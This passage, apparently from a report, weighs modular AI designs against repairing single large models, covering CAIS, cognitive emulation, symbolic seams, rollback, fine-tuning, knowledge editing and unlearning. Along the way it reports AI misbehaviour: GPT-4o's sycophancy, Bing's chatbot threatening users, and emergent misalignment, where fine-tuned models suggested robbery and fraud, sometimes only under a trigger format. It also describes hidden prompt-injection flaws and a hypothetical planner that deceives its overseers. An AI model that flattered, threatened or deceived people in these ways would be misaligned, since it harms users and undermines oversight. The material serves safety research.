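Real cases often fall in between. If the engineers know that faults arise only between pairs of modules, they have 45 pairs to test with nine combinations of versions each, or 405 in total. Each run of the whole system covers 45 of these combinations, so a few dozen well-chosen runs could be enough. But these runs would miss a fault that appears only when three particular versions are combined.

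A company that patches one of ten modules and leaves the other nine fixed has only one new system to test, although it may have to test that system thoroughly. There are many more systems when other people choose the remaining modules. If customers run their own mixtures of three versions of each, the patched module may end up in any of 3⁹ = 19,683 different systems. Its maker can test it just once before release only if the interfaces hold, and with learned components that has to be checked by experiment.

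### When a bad redesign cannot be thrown away

The zero in Q(*k*) means that a failed redesign costs only what it took to make and test. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) lists the conditions under which this kind of valuation applies. Two of them cause difficulty for safety: people must be able to rank the results afterwards, and to decide whether to use a result after seeing it. Clark and Baldwin argue that many designs can meet the second condition if designing is kept separate from production, as when an engineer tests a drawing or a prototype before the factory starts work.

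An AI module can pass its tests and still have a safety flaw that appears only in use. The company can rank three invoice-reading modules by their accuracy on a thousand old invoices. But unless someone also tests for it, the company won't know that the most accurate module follows instructions a fraudster has hidden in a document. It may lose money before it rejects that module.

In the earlier example, two attempts at a new reader were worth 18. The company installs a replacement if at least one attempt beats the old reader, which happens three times in four. Suppose an installed replacement has a 3 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that causes a loss of 1,000 before anyone notices. The expected loss is 0.75 × 0.03 × 1,000 = 22.5, which is more than the gain. The old reader may also have hidden flaws, so the 3 per cent should include only the risk that the replacement adds. A patch that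 removes a known, serious fault could easily be worth installing despite that risk.

Hidden harm also weakens the case for splitting a system into many modules. Designers replace about half of the modules in each round. If every replacement carried the same risk, the expected harm would grow in proportion to the number of modules, *j*, while the gain grows only with √*j*. If the risk instead shrank in proportion to module size, the total expected harm would stay the same and splitting would still be worthwhile. There is little reason to expect this in the payment assistant, where the payer may be the smallest module and is the only one that can move money.

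In the theory, variation is also a benefit, because a wider spread of candidates makes the best one better. Baldwin contrasts this with a factory process in which every step is essential, so the slowest step limits the output of the whole line and variation in any step does harm. The payment assistant has both kinds of variation. The company benefits if the candidate readers differ a lot before it chooses one, but it suffers if the chosen reader's performance varies from day to day.

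Factories protect themselves with buffers, which are stocks of half-finished goods or time lags between steps. A buffer could also restore some of the freedom to discard a bad result. The company could hold each payment order overnight before the payer sends it, or run a new reader beside the old one for a month and compare their records without acting on the new ones. Baldwin notes that buffers require time and capital. A day's delay matters little for an assistant that pays monthly bills, but a system that brakes a car must act immediately.

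According to *Strategic Technical Debt* (2026), work in the tradition of Baldwin and Clark prices the flexibility that good design provides. The paper sets out to price the liability that bad design creates. The safety case for modularity needs to consider both. The ability to replace a module quickly is worth more when its failures do more damage, but so is the ability to keep a bad replacement out.

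### Dividing too finely or in the wrong places

The argument so far assumes that designers know which parts depend on one another. Baldwin and Clark relied on a design structure matrix, a square table that lists every design decision along both edges and marks which depends on which. Modules appear as dense blocks of marks along the diagonal. Baldwin acknowledges in a retrospective that this table is hard to fill in. Analysts have to interview the people who do the work, who may not realise what they know, and the product must already exist. Most companies let their systems grow and discover missed dependencies when they cause errors. The method is even less useful inside a trained network, because there is no one to interview about how the weights depend on one another.

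Intel's Itanium processor illustrates a danger of dividing a design. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) quotes a press account of the project, which employed as many as 500 people. The architects divided the chip's functions into modules and gave each to a separate group. When the project's leaders first fitted the modules together in 1996, the chip was too big to manufacture economically, and the modules kept growing as the groups refined them. A new manufacturing process solved that problem. Engineers then began to speed up the slowest signals, but their small changes upset the timing elsewhere, so one group's improvement could force hundreds of other people to redo their work.

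Ethiraj and Levinthal used a simulation to test whether dividing a system too much is worse than dividing it too little. Each simulated product had 30 yes-or-no decisions, grouped into five true modules of six decisions each. Decisions within a module affected one another strongly, and there were few links between modules. Each decision contributed a random number between 0 and 1 that depended on that decision and the ones linked to it, and the product's performance was the average of the 30 contributions.

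The simulated designers did not know the true structure. They divided the decisions into equal groups, anywhere from one group of 30 to 30 groups of one. In each period, every group picked one of its decisions at random and reversed it if that improved the group's own performance, regardless of the effect on other groups. This is close to patching modules in parallel and accepting each patch based only on its own module's tests.

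After 100 periods, products with the correct five modules averaged a performance of 0.680. Undivided products averaged 0.663 but were still slowly improving, and by period 1,000 they had reached 0.685, slightly above the level where the five-module products had settled. With 30 modules, performance stopped improving after about ten periods and then cycled between 0.565 and 0.575, because one group's improvement kept undoing another's, and the second group's response then undid the first's.

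The exact position of the boundaries mattered less than one might expect. Products with three or six modules did about as well as those with five, although none of their boundaries matched a true one. Products with ten modules did significantly worse because each true module was cut in half, even though they had a boundary at every true division. However, all the modules in a product were the same size, so the simulation is weak evidence of what happens when designers assign a few crucial decisions to the wrong module.

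Ethiraj and Levinthal also let firms copy whole modules from one another. When copying was the only way to improve, too many modules did less damage than too few, the reverse of the earlier result. When firms both copied and adjusted modules, too many was again the worse mistake. A company that only swaps one vendor's finished component for another's can therefore divide its design more finely than one whose engineers keep modifying the components. Copying worked best when firms could see how well each module performed. With only ten firms to copy from, this was more useful than knowing which firm had the best product overall. A company that swaps readers would therefore need accuracy figures for each one on the market, not just reports that another company's payment assistant works well.

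The simulation measured performance, not safety, and its simulated designers never tested the whole product before accepting a change. Real engineers can run that test, and it would catch many of the patches that help one module and harm another. But they would have to repeat it after every patch, which is the work that dividing the system was supposed to avoid. Ethiraj and Levinthal advise erring towards fewer, larger modules when the dependencies are poorly understood. For the payment assistant, that could mean keeping the reader and planner together until the company knows how each affects the other. The payer could still be separate from the start, because its task is narrow and its list of approved accounts is easy to check.

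## What do proposals for building AI from separate parts promise?

Parnas, Baldwin and Clark developed their theories for ordinary software and computer hardware, but other researchers have since proposed building AI itself from separate parts, mainly for safety. The most ambitious proposal is Comprehensive AI Services, which Drexler (2019) set out in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler thought people could get the range of abilities they expect from advanced AI by using a large collection of narrower services. He was arguing against a common picture of advanced AI as a single system that learns to do almost anything, improves itself and pursues its own goals in the world.

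### General ability from bounded services

Drexler defined a service as a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, specified that a service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translation is the standard example. A good translator may need to know a lot about law, engineering and history, but it takes in one text, returns another and stops.

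When a client needs something new, development services design, train and test another service to provide it, so the collection as a whole has general ability without any single service having to do everything. The development services would include critics that look for faults in a design, testers, and models that predict whether people would approve of an action. As in Parnas's scheme, each service hides its inner workings behind its interface.

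Drexler's approach to patching relied on keeping development separate from use. Each version stays unchanged after release. Developers collect experience from every copy in use, correct faults centrally, test the new version and send it out. If *N* self-driving cars pool their experience and developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, he reasoned, any one car's chance of meeting a given error is at most 1/*N*. With 100,000 cars, one meets the error and the others receive the correction before they meet it. But the maker of a single undivided network can pool experience and send out updates in the same way. The further advantage of separate components is that developers can test one part thoroughly, such as the vision system, and reuse it elsewhere.

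Drexler's case for auditing is more distinctive. He assumed that the inside of each component might never become readable, so he proposed monitoring what goes into and out of each one. A component cannot pass on information it does not have, however it encodes its messages. If the payment assistant's payer has never received the customer list, an auditor can rule out the payer as the source of a leak. Developers can also give a component an outside tool during training so that it does not need to develop the same skill internally. Each use of that skill then shows up as a call to the tool. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food, and a call to a service for synthesising neurotoxins would trigger a warning.

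He also expected separate services to check one another, as engineers do when they compare rival designs or send one out for independent review. A reviewing service is useful only if it can catch errors that the other service misses, so the check is weaker when both run on the same language model.

### Do tasks split into parts that people can specify?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler, doubted that many complex tasks divide this way. His example in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019) was the commentary itself. It drew on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through reading and conversation and kept revising as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the commentary.

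Ngo objected to requiring that people specify each module's role and interface, or even understand them, though he had no objection to modules themselves. He expected modules that emerge from training to perform much better. Such modules would lose the property that Drexler's safety argument depends on. Ngo wrote that if any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and combining them would be unsafe in all the standard ways. He saw a dilemma for Drexler, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified system.

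Shah similarly expected structured systems to come first, because they need less computing power, and integrated ones to gradually replace them, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing.

Drexler answered this objection in his report by arguing that a general system has no single "end" to train towards, since driving and conversation have different inputs, outputs and measures of success. He also argued that components trained in depth can be more robust. Children rarely chase balls into the road, so a system trained only on driving may not learn to expect it, but a model of human behaviour that also covers playgrounds would. When Shah raised the objection by email, Drexler replied that unified agents seem more efficient only because of "an illusion of simplicity", since they need the same mechanisms as a modular system but keep them hidden inside.

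The playground example is an argument for varied training data, which a single network can also have. Drexler's reply to Shah is stronger, but it shows only that a general system must contain machinery for many tasks. People may still be unable to divide that machinery in a useful way.

A participant in the discussion of Shah's summary suggested a compromise in which services stay separate but are trained together. A language service could supply a keyboard corrector, a translator and several text classifiers, and each would send its errors back to improve the shared service. Shah answered that the information passing between them would probably become more specialised and harder for people to read. An auditor inspecting that information would then learn less from it.

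### Do services stay bounded?

A person or system also has to choose and combine the services for each new task. Ngo pointed out that a service trained to do this would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to run for long periods to supervise complex plans. If it pursued its own goal, it could use all the other services to achieve that goal. He guessed that Drexler would divide this supervising service into bounded services too, which would return them to their disagreement about whether the divided version could compete.

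Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion of Shah's summary, raised a simpler case. Someone asks a planning service for a plan to cure cancer. The service is bounded because it stops after returning a plan, but the plan could still cause human extinction and include deceiving anyone who might prevent it. Shah accepted that he had put the point wrongly, but he thought dangerous steps would be easier to find and fix in a plan than in the service's own behaviour. Dai, however, was imagining a developer in a hurry who no longer required plans that people could read and passed them straight to a machine. A third participant, Peter McCluskey, thought Drexler wanted people to break a goal as broad as curing cancer into narrower tasks first.

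Dai's example shows that limiting a service's running time does not limit its effects. The payment assistant's planner may finish in two seconds and still order a ruinous payment. The payer's list of approved accounts protects the company by restricting what anyone can do with the planner's output.

Drexler did not claim to have removed these dangers. He wrote that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, that combinations of services might start to behave like agents without anyone intending it, and that good development services would make dangerous agents easier to build. He asked for more research on which combinations cause problems.

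In 2023, after language models had spread, Drexler revisited the report. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one language model could translate, summarise and write code. He conceded that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a single general system would be more complex to build. General agents also looked more accessible than he had thought. He still thought the services model described how people use AI well, because developers adapt general models to narrow roles with prompts and further training.

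That change weakens his auditing argument more than he acknowledged. In 2019 he could write that a component would reliably lack skills far from its task, so a translation system would not know how to steer a vehicle. Developers who make a translator by prompting a general model have no such assurance. An auditor can still trace which private documents a component has received, but can no longer infer from its role what it learned in training.

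Comprehensive AI Services remains a conceptual model, and Drexler built no system to test it. Products that connect several models and tools resemble his description, but that is not evidence that they are safer.

### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022 to work on controlling AI, proposed building AI systems to be less opaque from the start. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) uses the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone understanding how. The company wanted to build systems from simpler parts that people understand, use Magic only where necessary, and keep track of where it is. It compared this to the programming language Rust, which lets programmers bypass its memory protections only in sections marked "unsafe", so a reviewer knows where to look.

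The "emulation" copies human reasoning steps, not brain cells. Conjecture wanted a system that is good at chess for the same reasons people are. As a test, it proposed that an organisation should be able to replace a person with such a system without drastically changing how the organisation behaves. The system would be more predictable because people have long experience of what human-like abilities can and cannot do. Conjecture admitted that this was a slower route to powerful AI and withheld most of the technical details.

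According to Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy (2024), in *2 Years*, the company breaks a task into primitive building blocks, has hybrids of language models and ordinary software perform each block "with perfect accuracy", and combines the blocks into larger tasks. He said that the system, given ten simple tasks, would do all ten in order every time. Accuracy has to be close to perfect for this to scale. If each block works 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a chain of ten succeeds 99 per cent of the time, but a chain of a thousand succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. Leahy mentioned a first group of business customers but published no test results.

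*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) contains the company's fullest argument about patching. It retells a former programmer's account of working on Oracle's database. After changing a single line, engineers had to run millions of tests for days, then adjust obscure settings until the thousands of failed tests passed. Leahy and Alfour consider AI development worse because Oracle's engineers can at least test small pieces of their code in isolation, whereas AI developers who improve a model's score on one evaluation often lower its score on another and cannot predict when.

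Their argument about auditing concerns responsibility. If a Facebook programmer had written a line of code that made members of an ethnic minority less visible, a court could find the line, its author and the managers who approved it. When the same effect comes from a trained network, there is no such line, and the company can blame "The Algorithm".

The components in Leahy and Alfour's proposal are "tactics", short, human-readable programs that may call a language model. One inspiration was Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing small programs and reusing them in later ones. Voyager saved each new skill as a readable file and left GPT-4's weights unchanged. People can review programs like these before they run, monitor and pause them while they run, and study the record of the run afterwards.

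Alongside sensible programs for crafting a chest or mining coal, Voyager also saved clutter such as "mineFiveCoalOresV2". Leahy and Alfour criticise such programs as badly abstracted and say they still have to solve the problem of keeping a growing library in order. The clutter complicates patching because an engineer who finds a fault in how the system mines coal has to look for every variant that repeats it.

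Even a readable program can depend on an important step that reviewers cannot inspect. In one of the roadmap's examples, a single line of code prompts a language model for a random fluffy mammal. A reviewer can see where the program calls the model and what it returns, but not how the model produced that answer. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* recommends using language models sparingly for specific, predictable tasks, which would limit the problem. But people mostly use language models for tasks they cannot write out as ordinary code, and in those cases the readable code will often do little of the work.

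By the end of 2024 Conjecture had built a platform for running tactics and an early version of a programming language for them, which Leahy and Alfour described as far from complete. They also wanted to train models on general patterns first and add facts one at a time, but could not afford to. Cognitive emulation was the last of five phases and still largely speculative. Conjecture has advertised the platform by promising that customers can "review every step of the process". This promise covers what customers can observe, but not how often reviewers would catch a fault or how much work a repair would take.

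### Small modules and normal accidents

A third argument for separate parts comes from the study of industrial disasters. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some technologies accidents are a normal result of how the system is built, so people should design for them. The risk depends on complexity (how much parts interact in ways that operators cannot easily see) and coupling (how directly trouble in one part affects the next). Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow's coupling includes time, which the software measure of Stevens and colleagues leaves out. Two modules with a very narrow interface are still tightly coupled in his sense if the second acts before anyone can intervene.

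For AI, Perrow's principles favour small specialised modules with pauses and checks between them. They also suggest assembling modules only when a task needs them and taking them apart afterwards. Nuclear fuel factories follow a similar rule, bringing together only as much enriched uranium as the next rods require, so that a critical mass cannot form by accident. A general model brings all its abilities to every task, whereas a payment assistant built on these principles would load its foreign-currency module for a foreign bill and then unload it. Developers could similarly attach and detach small sets of extra weights within one network.

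If an AI system were built from separate modules, engineers could retrain or replace a faulty module alone, and auditors could set stricter tests for the modules whose failure would do most harm. Developers might also interrupt a model that was pursuing a plan of its own by regularly resetting it and giving its unfinished work to a fresh copy. However, repeated retraining is expensive, and the unfinished work could carry the plan over to the next copy.

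Assembling modules for each task and dismantling them afterwards is still only a proposal, but Microsoft tried something related with the chatbot in its Bing search engine. After the chatbot threatened users, the company limited conversations to five turns a session and 50 turns a day, because very long conversations seemed to bring out the behaviour. The limit appeared to help, but it only reset an undivided model sooner, so it is evidence for resets and not for modules.

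Dividing a system makes it less complex, in Perrow's sense, only if fewer hidden interactions remain. The assistant is easy to follow if it always passes a bill from reader to planner to payer. If it instead chooses which of ten optional modules to use for each bill, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and some may first occur in live use.

### Symbolic seams

The most detailed recent proposal, *Beyond Monolithic Models* (Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026), concentrates on the connections between components. It specifies little about the components themselves, which can be neural networks, ordinary programs or mixtures of the two. It proposes placing "symbolic seams" at the connections. A seam is a checkpoint that one component's output must pass before another can use it.

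Each seam works with three things:

- A *typed boundary object* is the record that crosses the seam. Its specification lists the fields, the kind of data in each and the permitted range. For a learned component it can include statistical properties, such as how closely stated confidence must match actual accuracy.
- A *versioned constraint bundle* is a numbered set of rules that the seam applies to the record. Engineers can edit the rules, or go back to an earlier version, without retraining a model.
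- A *decision trace* records which version of the rules the seam applied and the evidence for the result.

Schuler and colleagues write the seam as a function:

φ : *T*ᵢₙ × *C*⁽ᵛ⁾ → *T*ₒᵤₜ × Status × Trace

A seam takes an incoming record of type *T*ᵢₙ and version *v* of the constraints *C*, and returns an outgoing record of type *T*ₒᵤₜ, a status and the trace. The payment assistant's four-field record is already close to a boundary object. A seam would add the rules, their version number and the stored reason for letting a record through.

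Their example is a company assistant that answers questions, drafts tickets and starts workflows under access and approval rules that keep changing. Suppose the company starts requiring the finance department's approval for software purchases above €5,000. An engineer adds the rule to the constraint bundle, which goes from version 12 to version 13, then reruns stored purchase requests through the seam. A request for €4,000 should still pass, and one for €6,000 should now wait for approval. If the new rule also blocks something it shouldn't, the engineer restores version 12. The models that interpret requests and draft tickets don't change.

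Schuler and colleagues compare this with two other designs.

| Design | Where the approval rule is | How engineers change it | What they check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | In training data, fine-tuning or one large prompt | Retrain the model | The whole system |
| Chain of prompts | In pieces of prompts and scattered checks | Edit the prompts | Unclear, because no agreed contract defines it |
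| Symbolic seams | In a versioned constraint bundle | Release a new version | Records and decisions at the affected seam |

The comparison is a little unfair to the single model, since an engineer can change a prompt without retraining anything. The advantage of seams also depends on the boundary object staying the same. If purchase requests have no field for the price, adding the new rule also requires changes to other components, as with the order number in the payment assistant.

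A seam lets an auditor check whether the system followed its rules without having to work out why a model gave an answer. The trace can show that version 13 was in force, that the request listed a price of €6,000 and that the seam held it for approval, but not that the model read the price correctly. If the payment assistant's reader turns "1.250" on a German bill into 1.25, an ordinary type check lets it through because it is a valid amount in the right field. A statistical check might detect that German bills had suddenly become tiny, but only after a number of them had passed. Schuler and colleagues accept that a seam makes the declared interface checkable but does not guarantee the reasoning that follows.

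Symbolic seams are a concept and a research agenda, with no working system or measurements. The approach still needs ways to write checkable contracts for components whose outputs vary, to estimate the effect of replacing a component without testing everything, and to ensure that traces match how the system really decided. The proposed test for comparing the three designs is to change policies and swap components, then measure how far each change spreads, how much checking it takes and how often contracts break.

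They also concede that end-to-end training can improve performance because it exploits connections between components that boundaries would restrict. Designers therefore have to decide where a boundary is worth the possible loss in performance. The approval step is a good place for one because its rule is exact and likely to change. A boundary in the middle of interpreting an employee's request would be much harder to specify, for the reason Ngo gave about writing his essay.

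## How well can a single large model be repaired and inspected?

Most AI products now rely on a large network that is not divided into modules. To correct faults in it, developers can restore an earlier version, train the model further, edit individual facts, try to remove a piece of knowledge, or put a separate filter around the model. Symbolic seams, cognitive emulation and the other modular proposals are worth adopting only if they improve on these methods.

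### Restoring an earlier version

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the repair. The company finished the release on a Friday and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. Late Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems.

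Restoring an earlier version of the model requires less retesting than any other repair, since its developers have already tested that version and millions of people have used it. Engineers can write a new system prompt in minutes without changing the weights, but it requires more retesting because it applies to every conversation. A sentence that discourages flattery, for example, could also make the model curt with someone in distress.

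Rollback can't correct a fault that every earlier version shares, and the misreading of "1.250" might be such a fault. It also discards whatever the update improved. Baldwin and Clark's theory predicts this loss, because the owner of an undivided design has to accept or reject each redesign as a whole.

OpenAI's account of the cause shows why the company could not simply remove the bad part. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when developers tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. One change added a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. During reinforcement learning, developers score the model's answers on several such signals and adjust the weights towards answers that score well. The additional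 signals weakened the main one, which had been holding sycophancy in check. All these changes alter the same weights, even if a project plan gives them separate owners and tests.

The combined model also generally looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. Retesting a whole model therefore protects people only from faults that someone has thought to test for.

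### Training the model further

If no earlier version is free of the fault, developers usually fine-tune the model. They collect inputs that trigger the fault, write a good answer to each, and continue training until the model gives similar answers. They then have to retest the model on every kind of task, because the training can also change its behavior on subjects the examples don't cover.

Emergent misalignment is the best-known evidence that such changes spread. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), summarizing the experiment, notes that secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as teaching material.

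In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect in fields other than code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They then asked each model 44 unrelated questions. A model trained on bad advice about car maintenance, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. All the datasets of wrong answers produced misalignment, and none of the correct ones did. Subtly wrong answers, which a reviewer is more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

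These experiments are relevant to repair because repair data can contain mistakes. When Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code the share had to reach three quarters. Nobody repairs a model by deliberately teaching it bad advice, so the experiments don't show that ordinary fine-tuning usually has such effects.

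*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports a related objection, that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic substitute for full training and that researchers should mix in harmless data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) did this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 per cent, even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code. But when they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure code data, the rate was 22 per cent for a model trained on only 20 per cent insecure code.

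In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Developers who revalidate a model after fine-tuning therefore have to include prompts that resemble the training data, and they can write those only if they know which examples were bad.

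### Corrections can spread too

The same tendency of training effects to spread can help a repair. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that they had misaligned by training it on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5 per cent misaligned. A developer may therefore be able to correct a broad fault without finding every situation in which it appears. If separate modules shared the same fault, the developer would have to correct it in each one.

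Training on a different subject repaired the model less completely, however. The model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The researchers suggested that such training mostly suppresses the spread and does less to reverse what the model first learned.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal* (2026) tested this kind of repair more widely. It paired 12 sources of misalignment with 12 sets of corrective data on the open model Qwen2.5-14B. Most of the corrective sets left little misalignment, regardless of its source. Two other open models gave similar results.

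In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) doubted that such repairs are as quick as they look. They trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to correct the model's misalignment, and further risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared and the repaired model could become misaligned again. The earlier result had partly reflected the form of the answers.

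*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) started with a model that had become misaligned through training on bad medical advice. It trained one copy on corrected medical answers and another on general conversation, with the same number of examples, training steps and answer tokens. After 107 steps, 2.4 per cent of the first copy's answers were misaligned, compared with 14.9 per cent of the second's. Corrected answers to other medical questions worked about as well as corrected answers to the original ones. The content of the corrections therefore seems to matter, and their effect can extend beyond the questions they cover.

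Epifano also tried repairing the training data and training again, which is the closest equivalent to correcting source code. The data was half bad medical advice and half ordinary conversation, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers 28.5 per cent of the time.

| Repair to the bad medical examples | Misaligned answers after deleting them | Misaligned answers after correcting them |
|---|---|---|
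| A quarter of them | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| Half of them | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the faulty examples barely helped, because the rest were enough to teach the same lesson. In code, by contrast, a programmer expects deleting a faulty line to remove the fault. Ordinary benchmarks may also miss large differences between models. All the models scored within one point of the original on standard medical exams, but a judge's ratings of their medical advice differed by more than 50 points out of 100.

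A repair that looks complete can leave some misalignment behind. Dubiński and colleagues trained their insecure-code model on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but adding the Python instruction raised the rate about tenfold, to 0.41 per cent. They used general conversation, the weaker treatment in Epifano's comparison, so targeted corrections might have removed more of the misalignment. A rate this low would be hard to notice in a test of a few hundred answers, but it could matter a great deal in a system that handles millions of requests.

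### Editing stored facts

Knowledge editing tries to make a smaller change than fine-tuning does. An engineer specifies a single fact, such as the name of a company's new chief executive, and an algorithm calculates a change to selected weights that will produce the new answer. MEMIT, a widely used method, treats a weight matrix *W* in certain layers as a kind of lookup table. A list of numbers *k* that represents the subject goes in, and a list *v* that represents what the model associates with it comes out. MEMIT looks for a change Δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

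Σ over new facts ‖(*W* + Δ)*k* − *v*‖² + λ · Σ over old inputs ‖Δ*k*‖²

The first part is small when each new subject produces its new association. The second part, weighted by λ, is small when the change has little effect on other inputs. The method estimates this effect from a large sample of text. Like a modular patch, the formula specifies what should change and penalises other changes, but it protects other inputs only to the extent that the sample represents them.

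Researchers normally check three things after an edit: that the new fact comes out, that it survives rewording, and that unrelated answers stay the same. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from*, added another check, because deployed models often receive retrieved documents that contradict what they learned in training. For facts that nobody had edited, he measured how strongly a conflicting document *c* moved the answer to a question *q*:

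*M*(*q*, *c*) = log P(alternative answer | *q*, *c*) − log P(remembered answer | *q*, *c*)

A positive value of *M* means that the alternative is more probable. *M* varies widely in a well-functioning model because not all documents deserve belief. Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B with several methods. The gentlest method, which trained a small set of added weights, left the model's score on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, unchanged but reduced the spread of *M* by 36 per cent. The model's accuracy fell from 59 to 47 per cent when it had to answer from a mixture of correct, outdated and misleading documents.

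That last test was deliberately harsh, since every question came with all three kinds of document. The gentle method also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Random changes to the weights that did similar damage to text prediction cut the exam score heavily, but they harmed the model's judgement of documents less than the edits did. This means the edits had a side effect of their own that the usual tests missed.

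In Anand's tests of five combinations of model and editing method, three of the edited models scored no better than random guessing on MMLU, although they still produced the new facts correctly every time. MEMIT preserved most of Qwen's ability but destroyed Mistral's. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of medical facts, MEMIT reduced LLaMA models to producing strings of punctuation within 100 edits, while a newer method, AlphaEdit, preserved most of their abilities. However, AlphaEdit was one of the methods that failed in Anand's tests after 1,000 edits.

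Newer editing methods preserve a model's abilities through more edits. *ManiEdit* (2026) found that two existing methods lost nearly all accuracy on three language tasks after 100 edits and a third did so by 500, while its own method stayed close to the original level. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) reports that a model kept nearly all its abilities after 10,000 simultaneous edits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, traced the collapse to repeated edits, which gradually disrupt the directions in which each weight matrix acts most strongly. General abilities depend on these directions, and a method that protected them worked for up to 20,000 edits. However, the studies mostly judged success by accuracy on general tasks, and Anand's gentlest method also passed that kind of test.

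An engineer who edits a model should therefore retest the fact, its paraphrases, the model's general abilities and its handling of documents. That is almost a full retest, which removes much of the appeal of a small change. Editing also suits only faults that someone can state as a fact. The payment network's misreading of "1.250" is a general error that affects thousands of different amounts, so no single edit would correct it.

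### Unlearning and filters

Unlearning alters a trained model so that it loses a piece of knowledge or a capability. Typically, developers train the model to do badly on examples of the unwanted knowledge while they keep training it on other text to preserve the rest. They then have to check that the model keeps related knowledge (a model that has lost its knowledge of pathogen design should still explain vaccines) and that the unwanted knowledge is really gone. The second check is harder to pass. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a test in which a little fine-tuning restored what an unlearning method had suppressed.

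Companies therefore rely mostly on other protections. According to Anthropic, developers train models to refuse harmful requests and screen their inputs and outputs with classifiers, which are separate models that sort text into categories. Neither measure changes the information stored in the model, so a determined attacker may still be able to extract it.

A classifier is still the easiest of these repairs to revalidate. Since the main model's weights stay the same, engineers don't have to retest its mathematics or French. They measure how many harmful requests the classifier misses and how many harmless ones it blocks, then test the classifier and model together. In the payment network, a similar check could hold any payment below a tenth of the supplier's usual bill. This would catch most payments of €1.25 for bills of €1,250. The network would still misread the amounts, and staff would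 have to correct each held payment by hand.

### What can people see inside one network?

An engineer who could see which part of a network caused a fault might not need to retrain or retest all of it. Networks contain some natural divisions, but these seldom match the ones a designer would choose.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of emergent misalignment using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents one layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They selected the 1,000 of GPT-4o's 2.1 million features whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice. They added each feature to the original model's activity, a technique called steering, and recorded how its answers changed. Ten features had strong effects. The one with the strongest effect, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations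 from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad advice.

This suggests why the fault spreads. GPT-4o had probably learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Strengthening an unpleasant one is an easy way to make bad medical advice more likely, but it also makes other harmful advice more likely, such as a suggestion to rob a bank. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in healthy models and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour.

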